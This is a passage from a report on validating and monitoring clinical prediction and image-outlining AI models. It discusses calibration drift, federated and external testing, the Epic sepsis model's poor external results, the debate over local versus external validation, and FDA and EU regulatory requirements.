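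A radiotherapy group reported 33 months of this kind of monitoring at the 2026 congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO (2026)). It compared the software's outlines of organs in the head and neck with the versions that clinicians had adjusted for treatment. The group required a score for surface agreement within 2 mm to be above 0.9 for critical organs and above 0.8 for others, and it limited the distance between the outlines to 2 mm. Fewer than 2% of outlines fell outside these limits for most organs, but about 20% did for the pharyngeal constrictors, the thin muscles used in swallowing. The group attributes the constrictor deviations mainly to the difficulty of correcting such thin structures by hand, and the deviations barely affected the calculated dose.

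The stability is encouraging, but the comparison favours the software because the clinicians started from its outlines, so any error they overlooked counts as agreement. A hospital can correct for this by asking an expert to outline a few cases a month from scratch.

Monitoring the AUROC alone is not enough for models that predict risk. Van Calster and colleagues describe models that predict kidney injury, developed on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested on later patients up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, while the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions.

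A useful model can also make its own monitoring data misleading. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a complication, and clinicians respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Then 15 patients have the complication instead of 30, so the model appears to overestimate the risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrated the model to match these outcomes, it would underestimate later patients' risk, and they might not get the treatment. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording which patients clinicians treated because of a warning.

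The hospital should decide in advance who can switch the system off and how staff will work without it. Once the system has been paused, a sensible first step is to look for recent changes to the scanner software, the imaging protocol or the data feed. If a shift in the model's scores caused the pause, the department has to refit the threshold and test it on other patients before restarting the system.

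### When the disease is too rare for a large test

Bringing the upper limit on the failure rate down to 5% takes 59 accepted outlines with no failures. A hospital that sees ten patients a year with a rare tumour would need about six years to collect them, but several hospitals testing together can do it sooner.

If privacy rules prevent hospitals from sharing scans, they can run a federated evaluation, in which each hospital tests the frozen model on its own patients and shares only summary results. If eight hospitals test 15 patients each and report 108 acceptable outlines in total, the estimated proportion is 0.90 with an interval of 0.83 to 0.94, the same as if the scans had been pooled. The overall mean Dice and its interval can be calculated from each hospital's number of patients, mean and standard deviation. An exact pooled AUROC is harder, because it requires comparing the scores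 of patients at different hospitals, but the hospitals can average their separate AUROCs. The hospitals should agree beforehand how experts will draw the reference outlines.

The interval of 0.83 to 0.94 assumes the 120 patients are independent. If outlines at the same hospital tend to succeed or fail together, with an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7, and the 120 patients give about as much information as 71 independent ones.

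Hospitals that can pool data for training as well as testing should use internal-external cross-validation, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend for models developed across several sites. The developers train the model on all but one hospital, test it on that hospital, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site. Every patient contributes to both training and testing, and the spread of the results gives a rough idea of how much performance varies between hospitals. With 15 patients at each hospital, much of that spread will be due to chance.

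If even the pooled group is small, the developers can narrow the range of patients they claim the model works for. For example, a model tested on adults with tumours above 5 mL should be offered only for such patients. In its draft guidance, FDA suggests that developers say in the device's labelling if the training data included few patients with a rare form of a disease.

The last resort is to have a clinician review every case. The model then supplies only a first draft, so patients' safety does not depend on the uncertainty threshold. The benefit is limited to the time the draft saves, which the department should measure because correcting a poor outline can take longer than drawing a new one. Each reviewed case also adds to the evidence if staff save the model's original outline.

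### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that should be treated early. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built a model into its software that warns clinicians which patients may be developing sepsis. Many hospitals were already using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of it in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021.

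"External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold in use, the model produced alerts in 18% of stays. Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, and the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. The sample included too many sepsis cases for chance to explain results this poor.

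Youssef and colleagues report that, after the criticism, Epic announced it would fine-tune the model to each hospital's mix of patients, which they see as a move away from the idea of one model that works everywhere. The case also supports the opposite view, because an independent test exposed the problem. If researchers had run such a test before the model spread, they could have warned every hospital at once. Local validation before use would have protected only the hospitals that did it.

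### External testing or repeated local validation

Many methodologists regard testing on independent sites as the minimum evidence that a model generalises. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call external validation an important but often neglected part of prediction research. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, stress that developers must evaluate a model in the populations and settings it is intended for, which links external testing to a particular use.

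Youssef and colleagues want to replace external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model before using it and again at regular intervals. They argue that researchers choose external datasets for their availability, and that one or two such datasets can't represent every place and time in which hospitals will use the model.

They also point out that some models use operational inputs, which describe how a hospital delivers care. They wouldn't expect a model that predicts readmission to work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, and would be suspicious of one that did. Their other main argument is that an external dataset can't show whether a warning helps, because that depends on what clinicians do with it, which differs between teams.

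Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever finally "validated", but they want more external testing, at many sites, followed by a local validation study before use and monitoring afterwards. Their best evidence is a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Performance varied so much that testing at only one site could have been misleading. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the prediction interval for a new site ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For the observed/expected ratio it ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital could see about a quarter as many deaths as the model predicted, or nearly twice as many.

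Van Calster and colleagues question journals that require "an external validation" in every paper about a new model. Researchers can meet the requirement by reporting one favourable site and leaving out the others. Van Calster and colleagues also caution that a lower external AUROC doesn't always mean a worse model. Across 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external tests, but about a third of the drop arose because the external patients were more similar to one another and therefore harder to rank.

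The positions differ on these points:

| Question | External testing as the minimum | Recurring local validation instead |
|---|---|---|
| What should the test show? | That the model's skill does not depend on one hospital | That the model works and helps here, now |
| Who does the work? | Mostly developers and independent researchers, before release | Every hospital, repeatedly |
| Should hospitals share one model? | Yes, since a test of a frozen model says little about a changed one | No, each hospital can adapt its own version |
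| What if a hospital has few patients? | It relies on results from elsewhere | Even a little local data is valuable |

The case for replacing external testing with local testing is weakest for small hospitals. A hospital that sees 30 patients a year with the condition would need almost five years to collect the 145 needed for a precise sensitivity estimate, and by then the data from the earliest patients would be out of date. If every hospital also fine-tunes its own version of the model, finding a fault in one version gives the other hospitals little warning about theirs. Small hospitals need evidence from elsewhere to decide which models are worth testing.

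Youssef and colleagues have the stronger case on thresholds. For example, some chest X-ray thresholds missed almost all edema at Stanford, and an external test in Hanoi would not have shown which threshold to use at Stanford.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, summarises a paper in JAMA Network Open about a model that warns of delirium (acute confusion) in patients aged 60 and over. Developers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York ran it live, without retraining, at a second hospital in the same health system. The AUROC was 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second. One transfer within a single health system is too little evidence for Yesil's claim that such models can keep their ability to rank patients by risk without local fine-tuning.

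Live use also provided results that the AUROC does not measure. At the second hospital, the monthly share of patients in whom staff detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6% after the model was introduced. However, only 25.9% of the patients whom the model flagged had delirium, so there were almost three false alarms for each correct one. The study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications. The patients before and after the model's introduction also differed in age, so the model may not account for the whole rise in detection.

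Local validation should follow external testing. A hospital with few patients should give more weight to the external results and how much they vary between sites, and use its own data mainly to check the flag rate and the threshold. A large hospital with many cases can learn most from its own patients, especially if the model uses operational inputs.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is the main guideline for papers on clinical prediction models. Under it, authors should describe the development and evaluation data separately, state the number and location of the centres, and justify the sample size. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and any differences between centres that they examined. According to Mansmann, a biostatistician in Munich, they should also refer to competing models and justify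 developing a new one.

The guideline covers reporting, so it does not require an external test or set a minimum number of sites. A paper on the invented hospital's 24 test patients could follow every item, and readers would then be able to see how little evidence there was.

### What the FDA asks for

FDA published its draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It planned to finalize the guidance in fiscal year 2026, but only as a lower priority, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Finalizing it became a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026, and the final version will contain recommendations rather than binding rules.

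The draft covers many of the steps in this report:

- **Independent data.** Test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and developers should have no access to them during development.
- **Number of sites.** A single site is generally not enough. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate".
- **Intervals.** The labelling should give confidence intervals for all performance estimates.
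- **Thresholds.** Manufacturers should explain how they chose them and report performance at each operating point. If hospitals can change the operating point, users need a way to see which one is active.
- **Version tested.** Manufacturers should describe any difference between the tested and released versions, so that reviewers can tell whether somebody adjusted the model after seeing the test results.

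The invented hospital's internal test would not meet the first two points, because all its patients come from the hospital that developed the model. Three sites are also few for estimating how much performance varies, as the earlier example with three AUROCs showed. If the manufacturer is outside the United States, FDA may want a larger share of US patients than it would for other devices.

The FDA encourages manufacturers to monitor performance after sale, including changes in patients, disease frequency, input data and users' behaviour. But it generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which covers devices similar to one already on the market. It may require a plan for new types of device or as a condition of approval for the highest-risk ones. So a hospital can't assume the manufacturer is watching for the problems described above.

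FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, covers plans for future changes to a device. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes which modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. A manufacturer could use one to get FDA's advance review of its procedure for refitting thresholds at new hospitals.

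### What the EU asks for

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to justify the amount of clinical evidence for the device's intended purpose and to continue collecting evidence after sale. It sets no minimum number of test sites.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include much diagnostic software. Test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is intended for, and the instructions must state its accuracy. The act does not specify a number of sites or require confidence intervals either, so it is less specific on these points than FDA's draft.

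Most hospitals won't see the effect of these duties for some time. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU Council approved amendments to the act in June. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 as a second date. The second date probably applies to medical devices, because they are regulated products rather than standalone systems. This fits the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), according to which the act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

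### Models that a hospital builds for itself

Many models trained on one hospital's patients never become commercial products. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that the US Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

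The EU's device regulation lets hospitals make devices for their own patients under lighter requirements. They have to justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs, and they can't transfer the device to another legal entity. If the invented hospital were in the EU, it could use its outlining model under this exemption, but would lose it if it supplied the model to a separate hospital.
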